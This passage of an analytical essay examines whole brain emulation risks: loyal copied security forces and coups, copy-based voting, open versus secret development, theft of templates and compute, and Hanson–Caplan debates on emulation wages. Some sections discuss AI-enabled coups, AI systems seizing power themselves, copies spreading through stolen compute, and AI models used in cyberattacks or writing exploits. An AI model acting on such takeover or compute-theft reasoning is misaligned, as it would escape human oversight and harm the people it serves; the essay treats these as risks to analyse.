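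This objection is much weaker when applied to a ruler who wants loyal guards. A firm that sacrifices innovation for obedience may go bankrupt, but a government can tax other people to pay for it. Guarding an armoury also requires less innovation than running a research laboratory. Contracts are a poor substitute for loyalty here because they work only if a court will enforce them, and a ruler planning a coup intends to control the courts. This part of Shulman's argument requires only a few thousand reliable copies in the right posts, which is close to the scale at which Hanson already accepts that copies will cooperate.

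Even there, an investigator who is reset every week will forget every case and do the job badly, and notes would only partly help. The ruler would have to choose between letting experienced officers drift and restarting them as beginners. Copies of a selfish person might not cooperate either, because each would want the money and rank for itself. The ruler therefore needs a template loyal to a cause or a commander, which leaves fewer candidates.

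A security force copied from one template would also share the same weaknesses. Bostrom and Shulman note that anyone with exact copies of a mind could experiment on them to find psychological vulnerabilities, then exploit those in all the other copies. A rival who stole the guards' template could test bribes or appeals to conscience on it until one worked, then try that one on every guard at once. A ruler who kept sole possession of the template would be the only one able to run those experiments.

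### Copied voters

In a democracy, a party with emulations might take power without soldiers, by copying the emulations until they outnumber other voters. Calo (2015) describes a similar problem, the "Copy or Vote Paradox", in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*. Calo imagines a self-aware machine that can have children only by copying itself. It claims the right to have them, which the US Supreme Court has called a basic civil right. The copies then ask to count towards representation in Congress and eventually to vote. If the law grants both the right to copy and the right to vote, anyone who can copy without limit can outvote everyone else. Calo's example is an artificial intelligence, and Calo doubts that one like it is coming soon. An emulation would be a harder legal case, because the original was a person who may already have had a vote.

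Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, observe that if digital minds were a large majority, democratic principles would give them control over public spending and the property system. They compare this to the problem people would face if they could duplicate themselves and elections might go to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones".

Suppose emulations can vote, and one side is losing an election by 52 percent to 48 in a state with a million voters. It needs 40,001 more votes. Running that many emulations continuously would be far beyond any existing computer. But if the law only required each copy to be awake for ten minutes to fill in a postal ballot, the job would take about 6,700 hours of running time. Each copy would need 20,000 GPUs while it ran, and renting them would cost $40,000 an hour, so the total would be about $270 million. A cluster of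 100,000 GPUs could run five copies at a time and finish in eight weeks, ignoring the time needed to load each copy. The cost would fall along with the price of compute.

As one remedy, the essay *3. Uploading* proposes that an emulation inherit the vote of the biological person it came from and share that single vote with all later copies, so making copies would not give anyone extra votes. Shulman and Bostrom mention a similar rule.

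But under this rule, if employers fill most jobs from a few lineages, millions of workers who have lived apart for decades might share one vote. In *Ideas wanted*, a LessWrong discussion about democracy among emulations, one participant points out that a copy with a hundredth of a person's vote, property and welfare payments may have too little to live on. Another suggests making new copies wait before they can vote, as children do, so that they have time to become different people. A third objects that owners could design copies not to diverge. If the government instead prescribed how copies must differ, it would in effect be choosing how they voted.

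Limits on copying would avoid some of these problems but would require policing private computers. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a democracy must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. Legislators could settle the voting rule before the first human emulation exists, so this route to power is easier to block than an economic lead or a loyal army. But a voting rule would do little about the campaign money and workers that a large lineage could supply, and nothing about a government whose own emulated officials counted the ballots.

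### Would emulated staff refuse?

The fear of loyal copies resembles a more immediate one about AI. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from Forethought, argues that replacing human staff with AI removes a check on rulers. A leader who wants to seize power has so far needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to run the state, and both can refuse. If AI systems do the same work and obey the leader, people can no longer stop the takeover by refusing to take part.

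Emulations differ from perfectly obedient machines because they start out as people. They would keep whatever conscience, fear and ambition the original person had, and some would refuse to fire on a crowd. In this respect, a government staffed by emulations should be safer than one staffed by obedient machines.

However, copying weakens the protection that comes from needing many people to obey. Suppose a coup needs 100 officers and each has a 5 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all of them obey is 0.95^100, about 0.6 percent. If all 100 are instead copies of one officer, face the same order in the same circumstances, and decide alike, that chance is 95 percent. Real officers influence one another, and copies with different postings would diverge, so the true difference would be smaller. But the ruler could also test the order on copies in a simulation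 first, and copy a different officer if they refused.

A ruler could also try to alter an emulation that refused. Shulman expected most experimental changes to the software to leave an emulation impaired or mentally ill, though a few might succeed, and an owner could delete the failures. Selection might also produce obedient emulations, but more slowly. Hanson argued in 1994 that cheap copying would favour minds that value life even when it is hard or short. If employers stop copying workers who object, the population will become more compliant without anyone editing a mind.

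An emulated army could also turn on the person who built it. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argues that anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust the AI systems carrying it out, and would make it easy for untrustworthy ones to take power themselves. Emulated officers pose the same danger. *3. Uploading* stresses that a faithful copy of a human being is not reliably devoted to other human beings, and could itself become a dictator. A general whose copies commanded every unit would have no rival officers to fear. A cautious ruler might therefore use copies of several different people as commanders and have them watch one another, but this would bring back some of the independent refusals to follow orders that copying had removed.

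## Would open development make emulation safer?

Developers could spread emulation from the start by publishing their methods and software as they went. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, tentatively recommended this. Their recommendation depends on several conditional claims:

- Emulation is probably safer if it comes sooner, because computers will be slower and its effects more gradual.
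- It may also be safer if researchers scan brains before they fully understand them, because the first population of emulations would then be larger.
- It is comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights to computing time. If thieves can easily take that time, emulation is more likely to destabilise world politics.
- Openness makes emulation safer if operators can secure the computers it runs on, and may make it more dangerous if they can't.

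They thought some arguments suggested that operators could secure the computers, so they leaned towards open science and open-source code. Open code would not require anyone to publish a scan or a template.

### Slower computers and a gradual start

Eckersley, then chief computer scientist at the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, gave some of the reasoning in an Open Philanthropy interview, *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015). If brain research finishes earlier, emulations must run on the slower chips of that time. Eckersley worried about how easily an emulation could turn resources into power. A billionaire who leads people badly will build a bad organisation, whereas an emulation with a thousand times the resources could make a thousand times as many copies, all with the same goal. Groups of emulations that feared one another might also attack first.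 Slow, expensive hardware would limit how quickly any of them could grow and give everyone else longer to respond.

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, explored how much spare hardware there might be when emulation arrives. The model runs 100,000 imaginary histories. Each draws at random the level of detail an emulation needs, a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, a path for chip prices, and dates for success in scanning and neuroscience. Emulation arrives when the last piece is ready:

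arrival = max(*T*-hardware, *T*-scanning, *T*-neuroscience)

Hardware came last in 56 percent of the histories, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. Sandberg then calculated how many emulations $1 million of hardware could run when emulation first became possible. The number was between a thousandth and one if hardware came last, but it could be enormous if hardware was ready earlier, reaching several billion in the most extreme quarter of outcomes.

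The percentages are weak evidence, because Sandberg guessed most of the inputs. With different historical chip prices, hardware came last in only 32 percent of histories and neuroscience in 51 percent. But the model shows why the order matters. If hardware comes last, researchers will have emulated small animals for years before they can afford the hardware to emulate a human, so everyone will have warning. A late breakthrough in neuroscience could come after the public had stopped paying attention, when plenty of computers could already run the resulting emulations.

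The world may no longer lack the hardware for brain emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* uses a forecast that the world would have AI chips equivalent to 40 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2026. At 20,000 H100s per emulation, that is enough for 2,000 emulations if the chips did nothing else. The essay also calculates that communication between chips would limit an emulation to about five times human speed. If someone finished the first human emulation today, emulations would therefore be few and fairly slow, as Eckersley and Sandberg hoped.

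But scans and brain models are probably decades behind, and chips keep improving. Suppose a cluster could run five emulations today. At recent rates of improvement, a cluster with the same number of chips could run about 550 in 20 years if memory speed is the limit, or about 295,000 if processing speed is. AI could also shorten the wait, as some experts surveyed by Caviola and Saad pointed out, but then computers built for AI would already exist when emulations arrived.

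The same essay estimates that $100 million spent before AGI would shorten the wait for emulation after AGI by only about three to nine days, because AI would redo most of the work anyway. If so, funders could do little to speed up emulation, even if getting it sooner would be safer.

Salamon saw an advantage in fast hardware. A developer with a four-year lead who can run emulations at a thousand times human speed has four thousand years of working time to design safer AI, compared with twenty years at five times human speed. A dictator could use the same head start to plan a conquest. Open development would shrink the lead in both cases, so it looks better the less one trusts whoever is likely to be ahead.

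### Who would the first emulations be?

Scanning brains before neuroscientists understand them well enough to emulate them could help, because many people could be scanned before the first emulation runs. If neuroscientists finish a good brain model while scans are still rare, the first person scanned can be emulated and put to work immediately, and their copies may fill many jobs before anyone scans a second person. If a thousand scans are already in storage when the model is finished, a thousand different people could start at about the same time.

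Eckersley and Sandberg considered this prediction weaker than the one about speed, and the two conflict. A stock of scans can build up only if neuroscience comes last, and Sandberg's model links that order to sudden breakthroughs and a glut of hardware. Also, nobody will have a thousand scans in storage at tens of billions of dollars each.

In 1994 Hanson also argued against delay, but because it would worsen inequality. The first few dozen people emulated could fill almost every kind of job if scanning a new person cost far more than copying an existing emulation, or if computers were so cheap that even the first emulations ran very fast. Early emulations would have more experience, lower costs and a record that employers could check. If politicians delayed emulation while computers kept improving, copying would get cheaper and the first emulations would run faster, so their advantage would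 grow. The change would also be more sudden, with a greater risk of military and social instability.

The part of this argument about experience still holds if scanning, rather than hardware, is the bottleneck. If scans are a year apart, an emulation running at five times human speed gains five years of experience before the next person is scanned. At a thousand times human speed, it gains a thousand years, though Hanson suspected that a mind might stop learning, or go mad, after a few hundred or a few thousand years. Slower scanning lengthens this lead, and the delay also gives hardware time to get faster.

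The part about cost is less secure. Suppose employers will spend *E* on emulated accountants over the useful life of a template, and a newly scanned person would be better at the job by a fraction *g*. A new scan costing *S* is worth buying when

*g* × *E* > *S*

If employers spend the same total, cheaper hardware lets them run more copies of each template without reducing the number of templates. If a scan costs $10 billion and brings a 10 percent improvement, employers must spend $100 billion on a profession to justify scanning someone new. If the price of a scan fell to $100 million, $1 billion would be enough, and many more professions could have their own templates.

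Delay could therefore reduce inequality if scanning gets cheaper in the meantime. A ban on emulating people might have that effect if it let scientists keep mapping mouse brains. If it also stopped work on scanners, it would produce the outcome Hanson feared, with fast computers and very few scanned people to run on them.

Even with cheap scanning and open software, the emulated population would not be a cross-section of humanity. Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, expected profit-seeking firms to scan the smartest and most conscientious workers they could find, and imagined most emulations being copied from a few hundred of the world's seven billion people. The number of independent parties that own those scans matters more for preventing capture.

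### How long would a secret last?

A closed project might not stay closed. In a 2008 blog post, *Emulations Go Foom*, Hanson argued that competition would be fierce and leaks common, so no leader could get far enough ahead to take over the world without a strong world government or a powerful cartel. Humans gained a vast lead over chimpanzees because useful genes could not cross between the species, but the first farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads because their neighbours could copy them. If emulation technology leaks as industrial technology did, publishing the work would only speed up a spread that would happen anyway.

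Shulman replied in the comments on Hanson's post that companies often keep technical secrets for months, and armies for much longer. Shulman's example was the Manhattan Project, which lost secrets to the Soviet Union partly because many of its scientists sympathised with communism, but guarded them better from the Nazis. An emulation project could choose staff who shared its aims, and a few months of secrecy might be enough if those staff were emulations running very fast.

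Shulman also thought that a state in the lead could do good with its secret. If it filled its emulated population with people loyal to a decent cause, it might disarm the world's dictatorships and prevent a ruinous scramble for resources. Publishing the method would let other states use it to build police states. This is a strong objection to openness for anyone confident about which state will lead and how it will behave. But outsiders would have little chance to check, and a worse government could start a secret project for the same stated reasons.

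### What could a thief take?

Even if the software is public, an attacker still needs computing power to run it and a template of someone worth emulating. Stealing computing power and stealing a template would be dangerous in different ways.

Stolen compute would let a group of emulations grow without paying for hardware. The new copies could then help to steal more. Suppose each stolen share of compute runs one copy, which needs *c* days to capture enough for another, and defenders take *d* days on average to find a share and shut it down. Each copy then produces about

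*R* = *d* / *c*

new copies before it is stopped. If capture takes 50 days and detection takes 100, *R* is 2 and the number of copies doubles with each round. If defenders cut detection to 25 days, *R* falls to 0.5 and the outbreak dies away.

Theft on this scale would be hard at first. A thief who needed 20,000 GPUs per copy would have to take over a large part of a data centre, and the owner would probably notice. If an emulation someday fits on a single chip, a thief could hide copies almost anywhere. This is another reason to think emulation would be safer while hardware is expensive.

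Defenders can't take back a stolen template as they could a hijacked cluster, and the thief can store it until compute gets cheaper. Hanson feared that pirates would force the copies to work. Such pirates could also torture them without leaving physical evidence. The stolen person's memories would be valuable too. A copy of a security engineer might know how to get into the computers of the engineer's employer, and the thief could question it repeatedly from the same saved state.

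Hanson thought emulations might protect themselves by living in physical bodies, with skulls rigged to destroy the contents if someone broke in, and by refusing to travel as data without strong encryption. But encryption in transit would not protect an emulation while it was running. Eckersley pointed out in 2015 that companies increasingly encrypted data in transit, but cloud servers usually decrypted it to work on it. Fully encrypted systems were technically feasible but inconvenient, so nobody built them. An emulation is processed whenever it is awake, so anyone who controlled an ordinary server running it could copy it.

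The case for openness depends on whether compute is secure. If it is, someone who downloads the software can run only as many copies as they can pay for. Rivals can do the same, and outsiders can look for flaws and hidden controls in the code. If compute is easy to steal, the first person to break into a badly defended data centre could use the downloaded software to run a workforce of emulations there. Secrecy would then at least keep the software from most thieves.

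### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

Eckersley and Sandberg wrote before AI could find and repair software flaws on its own. In August 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced the results of a contest in which AI systems searched widely used open-source programs for flaws that the organisers had planted. The finalists' systems found 54 of these flaws and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Both defenders and attackers could run such tools on public code all the time.

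Attackers have also made progress. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations, with the AI doing 80 to 90 percent of the work. Only a few of the attacks succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work. A few months later, Anthropic tested whether its models could turn known flaws in the Firefox web browser into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, succeeded 181 times.

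Better attacks make the time between finding a flaw and fixing it more dangerous. Fast repair may be enough for stolen compute, because it lowers *d*, but it comes too late for a template that someone has already copied. If 100 operators held the same template and each had an independent 1 percent chance of a serious breach every year, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent.

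Machine-checked proofs could help more than repairs. A programmer specifies what a program must never do, such as let one user read another's memory, and a proof checker confirms that the code never does it, whatever the input. This used to take too much labour for most software. The proof of seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code. AI now does some of that work. AutoVerus, a tool that Yang and colleagues published in 2025, wrote complete proofs for more than 90 percent of 150 small test programs.

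A data centre for emulations should be easier to prove secure than an ordinary office network, because it could run a few fixed programs and have very few outside connections. This somewhat supports Eckersley and Sandberg's guess that operators can secure the computers. But a proof covers only what the programmer thought to specify. It cannot stop a bribed technician from removing the drives or rule out a flaw in the chips.

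The balance may also depend on whether emulation comes before or after advanced AI. In *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a discussion on a science fiction forum, one participant argues that a highly capable non-human AI could probably hack or enslave an emulation easily. The same AI could also guard one. A small group with an open emulation program but only a second-rate AI to defend it would still be in danger, so openness about emulation protects people less if only a few people control the best defensive AI.

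### Would open research speed up AI first?

Even if operators could secure every computer, open research might cause harm before anyone had emulated a human. Salamon warned that progress in hardware, brain imaging or computational neuroscience would speed up AI modelled on the brain as well as emulation, but left open which would gain more.

AI developers have an advantage here because they don't need to reproduce a whole person. An emulation must reproduce memory, learning, emotion and much else before it behaves like the original, but an AI company could take a single discovery, such as a better rule for how connections between neurons change with experience, and build it into a system with no human personality. Emulation researchers might also be tempted to fill gaps in their knowledge by training the model until it performed well, which could produce a capable mind that wasn't very human.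 Either way, open publication would give AI companies the useful parts years before a complete emulation existed.

One reply is that neuroscience now contributes very little to AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* lists major advances in deep learning and finds a strong influence from neuroscience on only two, the idea of neural networks and an early design for recognising images. For transformers, the design behind today's language models, it finds none. The essay guesses that neuroscience accounts for about 3 percent of current AI progress, and that $100 million is about 7 percent of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. The resulting acceleration is

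0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

The essay estimates that a single grant would bring AI forward by 0.2 to 4 days. That is reassuring about one grant, but less so about a programme large enough to succeed. If the effect grew in proportion to funding, $10 billion would bring AI forward by about eleven weeks. An average also obscures the sudden large jump that critics fear most. The essay considers a 20 percent chance per decade that neuroscience produces a discovery worth five years of AI progress. That averages one year per decade, but the actual result would be either nothing or a five-year jump. Past neuroscience may also be a poor guide, because it never came close to explaining how a whole brain learns, which a successful emulation project would have to do.

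Others think emulation is worth the risk of speeding up AI, because they expect emulations to share human values. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) adds a reason from Bostrom: people have long experience of predicting human behaviour. The review also reports that a recent workshop rated emulation as potentially the most impactful way for neuroscience to help with AI safety, but also the least feasible. If emulation is that unlikely to succeed, a research programme is more likely to produce partial results, which AI developers can use, than an emulated person.

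Researchers could try to publish only the safer parts of their work, such as wiring diagrams, which probably help AI companies less than the rules by which connections change during learning. But a useful emulation needs both, so a group that kept the learning rules to itself would still control the technology. To keep those rules from AI companies until the emulation was finished, the group would have to work in secret, and the outside world might learn of the first human emulation only after the group had begun copying it.

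## What would free copying do to wages?

If many parties had emulations and nobody limited copying, pay in most trades would probably fall close to the cost of running the hardware. Hanson reached this conclusion in 1994 by imagining an emulated contract lawyer deciding whether to let someone else pay for a copy of her.

The original would keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, while the copy would start with only her skills. Hanson assumes that the original doesn't care whether the world has more people like her. She might then agree to be copied if she expected the copy to find its life worth living, which depends on whether its wages would cover some minimum standard of living. The copy would not need savings, because it could borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its wages.

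The same reasoning applies to a second copy and a hundredth. Each copy lowers pay a little, and she keeps agreeing to more until pay reaches her minimum. Even if most emulated lawyers refused to copy themselves for so little, wages would still fall. Suppose 97 of 100 emulated lawyers insist on $20 an hour for any copy and three would accept $2.51. Copies of the three can fill every post, so the wage falls to $2.51, and the other 97 must match it or leave the trade. Three biological lawyers willing to work for $2.51 would not have this effect, because they could do only three lawyers' work.

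The argument only holds if there are too many willing people for them to conspire to keep their price up. Wages would also take time to fall, because emulations would have to learn each job partly by working with colleagues. Hanson expected programmers to lose their jobs sooner than janitors, because early emulations would lack good bodies.

### A worked example

In an interview, Gizmodo's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson gives the wage for each type of job as a sum of costs:

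wage = hardware cost + (training cost ÷ number of trained copies) + premium

The hardware cost covers renting and running the computer. The premium is the extra pay needed to get two productive emulations to compete for the job.

Suppose a trade employs one million biological people at $40 an hour, and that an emulation's hardware costs $2.00 an hour and the premium is $0.50. Suppose also that training costs $320 million a year in total. Divided among 16 million copies who each work 2,000 hours a year, that comes to $0.01 an hour. The wage falls to the sum of these costs, $2.51 an hour, which is about a sixteenth of what people earned before.

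The number of emulations who find work depends on the elasticity of labour demand, which measures how strongly employers respond to a change in pay. At an elasticity of 1, a 1 percent fall in pay raises employment by about 1 percent. If the elasticity *ε* stays constant,

employment = 1 million × (40 ÷ 2.51)^*ε*

| Elasticity | Emulated workers | Total wages per hour | Compared with $40 million before |
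|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 million | $10 million | A quarter |
| 1 | 16 million | $40 million | The same |
| 2 | 254 million | $637 million | 16 times as much |

Total wages can therefore rise greatly while each worker earns very little. The million people who used to do the job could keep it only by accepting $2.51 an hour.

Skilled workers would lose most of the extra pay they get now, because a brilliant emulation costs no more to copy than a dull one. Econlib quotes a passage from Hanson's book in which employers respond by hiring more lawyers and fewer janitors than today.

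The exact wage is uncertain even if the mechanism is right. In *The Age of Em*, a book about an economy run by emulations ("ems"), Hanson (2016) predicts only that almost all wages would fall to within about four times the cost of hardware and utilities. With hardware at $2, a wage of $8 would fit that prediction. At $8, the trade would employ 5 million emulations if the elasticity were 1 and 25 million if it were 2. In a review also titled *The Age of Em*, Bayesian Investor (2016) notes that emulations would be able to restrain competition somewhat, and asks whether wages would settle 50 percent or 1 percent above subsistence.

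Hanson's prediction also assumes that 1,000 scanned people compete for jobs. If each scan after the first costs tens of billions of dollars, as Schons estimates, 1,000 of them would cost tens of trillions. In the early years, far fewer scanned people would compete, and premiums could be much higher.

The hardware figure is the biggest assumption in the example. On today's chips, an emulation would cost about $40,000 an hour, too much for anyone to hire one to draft contracts. At recent rates of improvement, the cost would fall to $40 an hour, the human wage, in about 13 years if processing speed is the limit, or 29 if memory speed is. It would reach $2 an hour in about 18 or 42 years, respectively.

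Factories would also have to build the hardware as fast as employers wanted it. If they had built enough for only two million emulations, and the million biological workers stayed in the trade, the wage for all three million would be about $13.33 an hour at an elasticity of 1. Employers would bid up the rent on the scarce computers to about $12.82 an hour, which would go to the computers' owners. The emulations would still have only 51 cents an hour for training and the premium.

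The lowest wage a worker can accept also depends on how much rest they insist on. In the Gizmodo interview, Hanson points out that a copy who works for eight hours and then ends costs a third as much per hour of work as one who also rests for sixteen. In the example, a worker who wanted the rest would need $6.51 an hour and would lose the job to one who accepted $2.51. Hanson thinks this saving would make most workers short-lived copies, even though they could not build on what they learned. Instead of ending a copy, an employer could let it retire to a slow life, with hardware that would cost about a fifth of a cent an hour at a thousandth of human speed.

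Emulated workers would also be customers, so demand for labour in the whole economy could grow with their numbers. A reader commenting on the economist Bryan Caplan's Econlib review of *The Age of Em* asked who would want what an emulation economy produces, much as one might wonder why anyone would want 254 million lawyers. Hanson replied that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its own members need to subsist, which for emulations means computers, energy and cooling.

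### Why one lineage could still win

If many parties hold templates, competition limits what any of them can charge, but one party could still get all the work. Suppose a thousand parties each own the template of a different lawyer, all the lawyers will work for $2.51 an hour, and the second-best does 90 percent as much work in an hour as the best. The second-best would then need $2.51 ÷ 0.9, or about $2.79, to do what the best does in an hour. The owner of the best template could charge just under that and take every job, because the other 999 owners, though free to enter the market, could not profitably match the price. With an elasticity of 1, that owner would run about 14 million copies and make $4 million an hour beyond what the copies need, or $8 billion in a working year of 2,000 hours.

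Today the second-best lawyer has plenty of clients because the best one is busy. Copying the best lawyer would remove that limit. Hanson expected a large fraction of all contract lawyers to be copies of one person, partly because clients who had dealt with one copy would know what to expect from the next. He thought large families of copies might do worse in trades that need varied ideas. In *The Age of Em* he predicts that most wages will go to the 1,000 most productive families, which will know one another well and discriminate against rarer ones.

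Whether a dominant lineage gives anyone power depends on who controls the copies. Hanson expects some people to offer themselves as open-source emulations that anyone may copy for any task. If the best lawyer did so, many employers could run her for little more than the cost of hardware, and no one could cut off the others' access to her. If one company owned the template instead, it could threaten to withdraw 14 million lawyers at once. Rivals could replace them only if they had trained templates ready and enough computers to run them, and wide access to scanning and software would not provide the computers.

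Central control would not save the biological lawyers' jobs either. A sole owner of emulated lawyers could set its price without being undercut by another template. If the elasticity were 1 and the emulations were paid only their running costs, the owner would profit most by charging just under $40 an hour. It would replace a million people with a million copies and keep nearly $38 an hour on each, or about $76 billion a year in total. At an elasticity of 2, it would charge about $4 an hour, run 100 million copies and keep about $200 million an hour in total. Under open competition, most of the gain would go to clients as cheaper legal work.

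### Could families or laws keep pay up?

Lineages would have a reason to limit their own numbers. Hanson suggested in 1994 that some would make copying decisions centrally to recover the cost of training, as a software company does when it sets the price of a program. This could work if the lineage had no close rival. But if a lineage held out for $10 an hour, an equally good one willing to work for $2.51 could undercut it by up to $7.49. The first lineage's own members would have the same incentive to make copies in secret.

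In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007), Hanson and Hughes argued over whether governments could do better. The debate began in 2006 after James Hughes, a bioethicist, called Hanson's scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia" in a book. Hanson replied that he had tried to forecast the result of light regulation, not recommend it. He said economists usually start with the simplest case and then ask what each policy would change.

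Hughes wanted limits on copying and laws to protect existing copies. He suggested a 50-hour limit on the working week and a rule that emulations spend at least 30 percent of their processor time on themselves. He argued that only existing people have rights, so a limit on copying would not wrong the people it prevented from existing.

Hanson answered that any policy that raised wages far above the cost of making emulations would stop the vast majority of them from existing. In the worked example, with an elasticity of 2, a minimum wage of $25 would leave about 2.6 million jobs instead of 254 million. That minimum might still appeal to biological lawyers, since some of them could keep working for $25.

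Employers would also try to evade wage regulation. Hanson imagined hardware that cost $1 a year per emulation and a legal wage of $100. An entrepreneur who needed 10,000 workers could pay $1 million a year legally, or run 10,000 hidden copies of himself for $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers. The copies would be unlikely to report him. Hanson found it hard to imagine regulation raising wages to more than ten times their unregulated level, which in the worked example would be about $25.

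Hughes replied that people already evade minimum wages and taxes, and that governments respond by enforcing the law better. He expected technology to make surveillance cheaper and thought voters should decide how much of it to accept. The two agreed that a wage floor would need global governance, because employers could otherwise move to places without one.

A high legal minimum wage could also expose emulations to the worse danger of slavery. Enslaving a worker is profitable when a free one would earn much more than his keep. Overcoming Bias' *Min Em Wage Enslaves?* quotes the economist Paul Krugman on Russian serfdom, which arose mainly in the sixteenth century, when newly opened land made free labour scarce and expensive. In the post's example, someone who ran a stolen copy would save $38 an hour if the market wage were $40, but only 51 cents if it were $2.51. Robin Hanson, who wrote the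 post, therefore thought that letting wages fall would protect emulations from slavery better than a minimum wage would.

### Would life on subsistence pay be bad?

An emulation earning a subsistence wage would not go hungry. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson argues that even poor emulations need not suffer pain, sickness, grime or exhaustion, and could spend their leisure in beautiful virtual surroundings. But he expects them to have little leisure, working perhaps 12 hours of each day as they experience it.

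In his review, Caplan asks why the owners of emulations would spare them pain when they could use it as a threat. Employers rarely use pain now because free workers would quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and Caplan argues that fear of execution made them build a bomb quickly. In a later post, Caplan (2016) predicts that a large majority of emulations would in effect be slaves. Most people would not regard them as human, so the law would not protect them, and their owners could choose docile people to copy. An owner could find out how much a template could do by giving a few dozen copies life-or-death incentives, then punish any later copy that did less.

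In an exchange published by Econlib (2016), Hanson replied that most people in history have not been slaves, even under strong competition, and that threats of pain seem useful only for routine physical work. The most productive people alive today, who are his model for emulations, do not work from fear of torture. Caplan answered that those people are free to leave. He added that past slave owners had to guess what each worker could do, so a very high quota would have forced them to punish nearly everyone. An owner of copies of a few well-tested people would know how much work each copy could do.

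Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's later post, doubts that owners would know so much. Tests predict performance only if the work stays much the same. If emulations ran about a thousand times faster than people, a worker whose human owner checked in once a day would experience three or four years between checks. Emulated managers could watch more closely, but McCluskey expects them to feel empathy for their staff. This is a good objection to Caplan's picture of a mature, fast economy, but it is much weaker for the early years, when emulations would run slowly enough for people to supervise them.

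Low wages would not remove the incentive Caplan describes, because an owner would gain from extra effort as well as from unpaid wages. If terror made a lawyer 30 percent more productive, the extra work would be worth about 75 cents an hour at a market wage of $2.51, which is more than the 51 cents an owner could save by paying only for the hardware. The right to quit would therefore protect an emulation from such treatment better than low pay would.

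Even if nobody mistreated the emulations, philosophers would disagree about whether it was good to create so many people with so little. Hanson told Hughes that creating a life worth living is good, and that preventing vast numbers of such lives counts against policies that would greatly raise wages, though not decisively. Hughes recognised that this reasoning leads to what philosophers call the repugnant conclusion, that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller, happier one. Hanson said it had never seemed repugnant to him. Caplan avoids the problem by doubting that emulations would be conscious. If they aren't, they can't suffer, and people benefit from their work.

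The emulations' own opinions of their lives would be hard to interpret. A worker who calls a hard life worthwhile may be right, but employers would have selected people who feel that way.

### Who owns the computers?

Biological people could lose their wages and still grow richer if they owned the capital. Caplan's slogan for this in Econlib (2011) was "Simon for people, Malthus for robots." The economist Julian Simon argued that people could keep getting richer as their numbers grew, whereas Thomas Malthus argued that population growth would push wages down to subsistence. Caplan expects people to live well on land, shares and machines, while the machines earn only enough to cover their upkeep. He also objects to Hanson's description of people in such an economy as marginalised, saying in his review that nobody would call foragers and subsistence farmers marginal if they owned 90 percent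 of the industrial world's assets.

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, gives this idea a mathematical form. Output depends on technology *A*, labour *L*, ordinary computers *M* and all other capital *K*:

*Y* = *A* *L*^α *K*^β *M*^γ, with *L* = *H* + *U*

Here *H* is human labour and *U* is labour by machines that can fully replace people, including emulations. While such machines are too expensive to use, *U* is zero and human wages rise with output. Once investors start buying them, they keep buying until a worker's wage equals the return from spending the price of one machine on ordinary computers. Wages then fall along with computer prices. In Hanson's numerical example, computer prices halve every two years and output doubles every 18 months. Over six years, wages would fall to an eighth of their starting level while output grew sixteenfold. A person who kept a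 fixed share of all capital would gain far more from it than they lost in wages.

Most people do not own such a share. A lawyer's main asset is the ability to earn $40 an hour, and that ability would become nearly worthless. Hanson suggested letting people trade fractions of their future wages for mutual fund shares before emulation arrives. He also warned that people might choose not to and later demand that politicians fix their mistake.

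The worked example suggests that there would be enough money to help the displaced lawyers. With an elasticity of 1, clients would gain about $111 million an hour from cheaper legal work, while the million lawyers would lose at most $40 million. But a tax on emulated labour alone would not make up that loss. At 50 cents an hour, it would raise $6.64 an hour for each displaced lawyer, and even a much higher tax could not raise the full $40, because employers would spend only $40 million an hour in total. With an elasticity of 2, the same 50 cents would raise about $88 an hour for each lawyer. To compensate people reliably, a government would need to tax capital or spending more broadly, or give everyone shares in advance. Hughes favoured a guaranteed basic income.

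Hanson noted that a tax on emulations would take from the poor to pay the relatively rich if each copy were counted separately. When Hughes asked for redistribution from rich to poor, Hanson asked which poor he meant. A worker with 14 million copies could be among the poorest individuals yet belong to one of the richest lineages. A retired human might have a far larger income than any copy but need much more to survive. Hughes admitted that the problem troubled him and that he had no settled answer.

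People could also lose their capital after emulation arrived. Caplan argues that if each generation of emulations had a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, and about 100 generations passed in a year, the chance for the year would be about 40 percent. Hanson replied that he had offered a reasonable hope of peace, not a guarantee. In 1994 he thought the best protection was to let emulations live, trade and borrow under the same institutions as everyone else, and he warned against taxing them especially heavily. Taxing emulations to compensate displaced workers could therefore make those workers' remaining property less safe.

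### If AI does the work more cheaply

In 1994 Hanson expected the emulation era to end once AI could compete with emulations on cost. In the Gizmodo interview he estimated that AI would need two to four centuries to match people in most areas if it kept progressing at its past rate. AI has since advanced far faster than that rate, so emulations may have to compete with it from the start.

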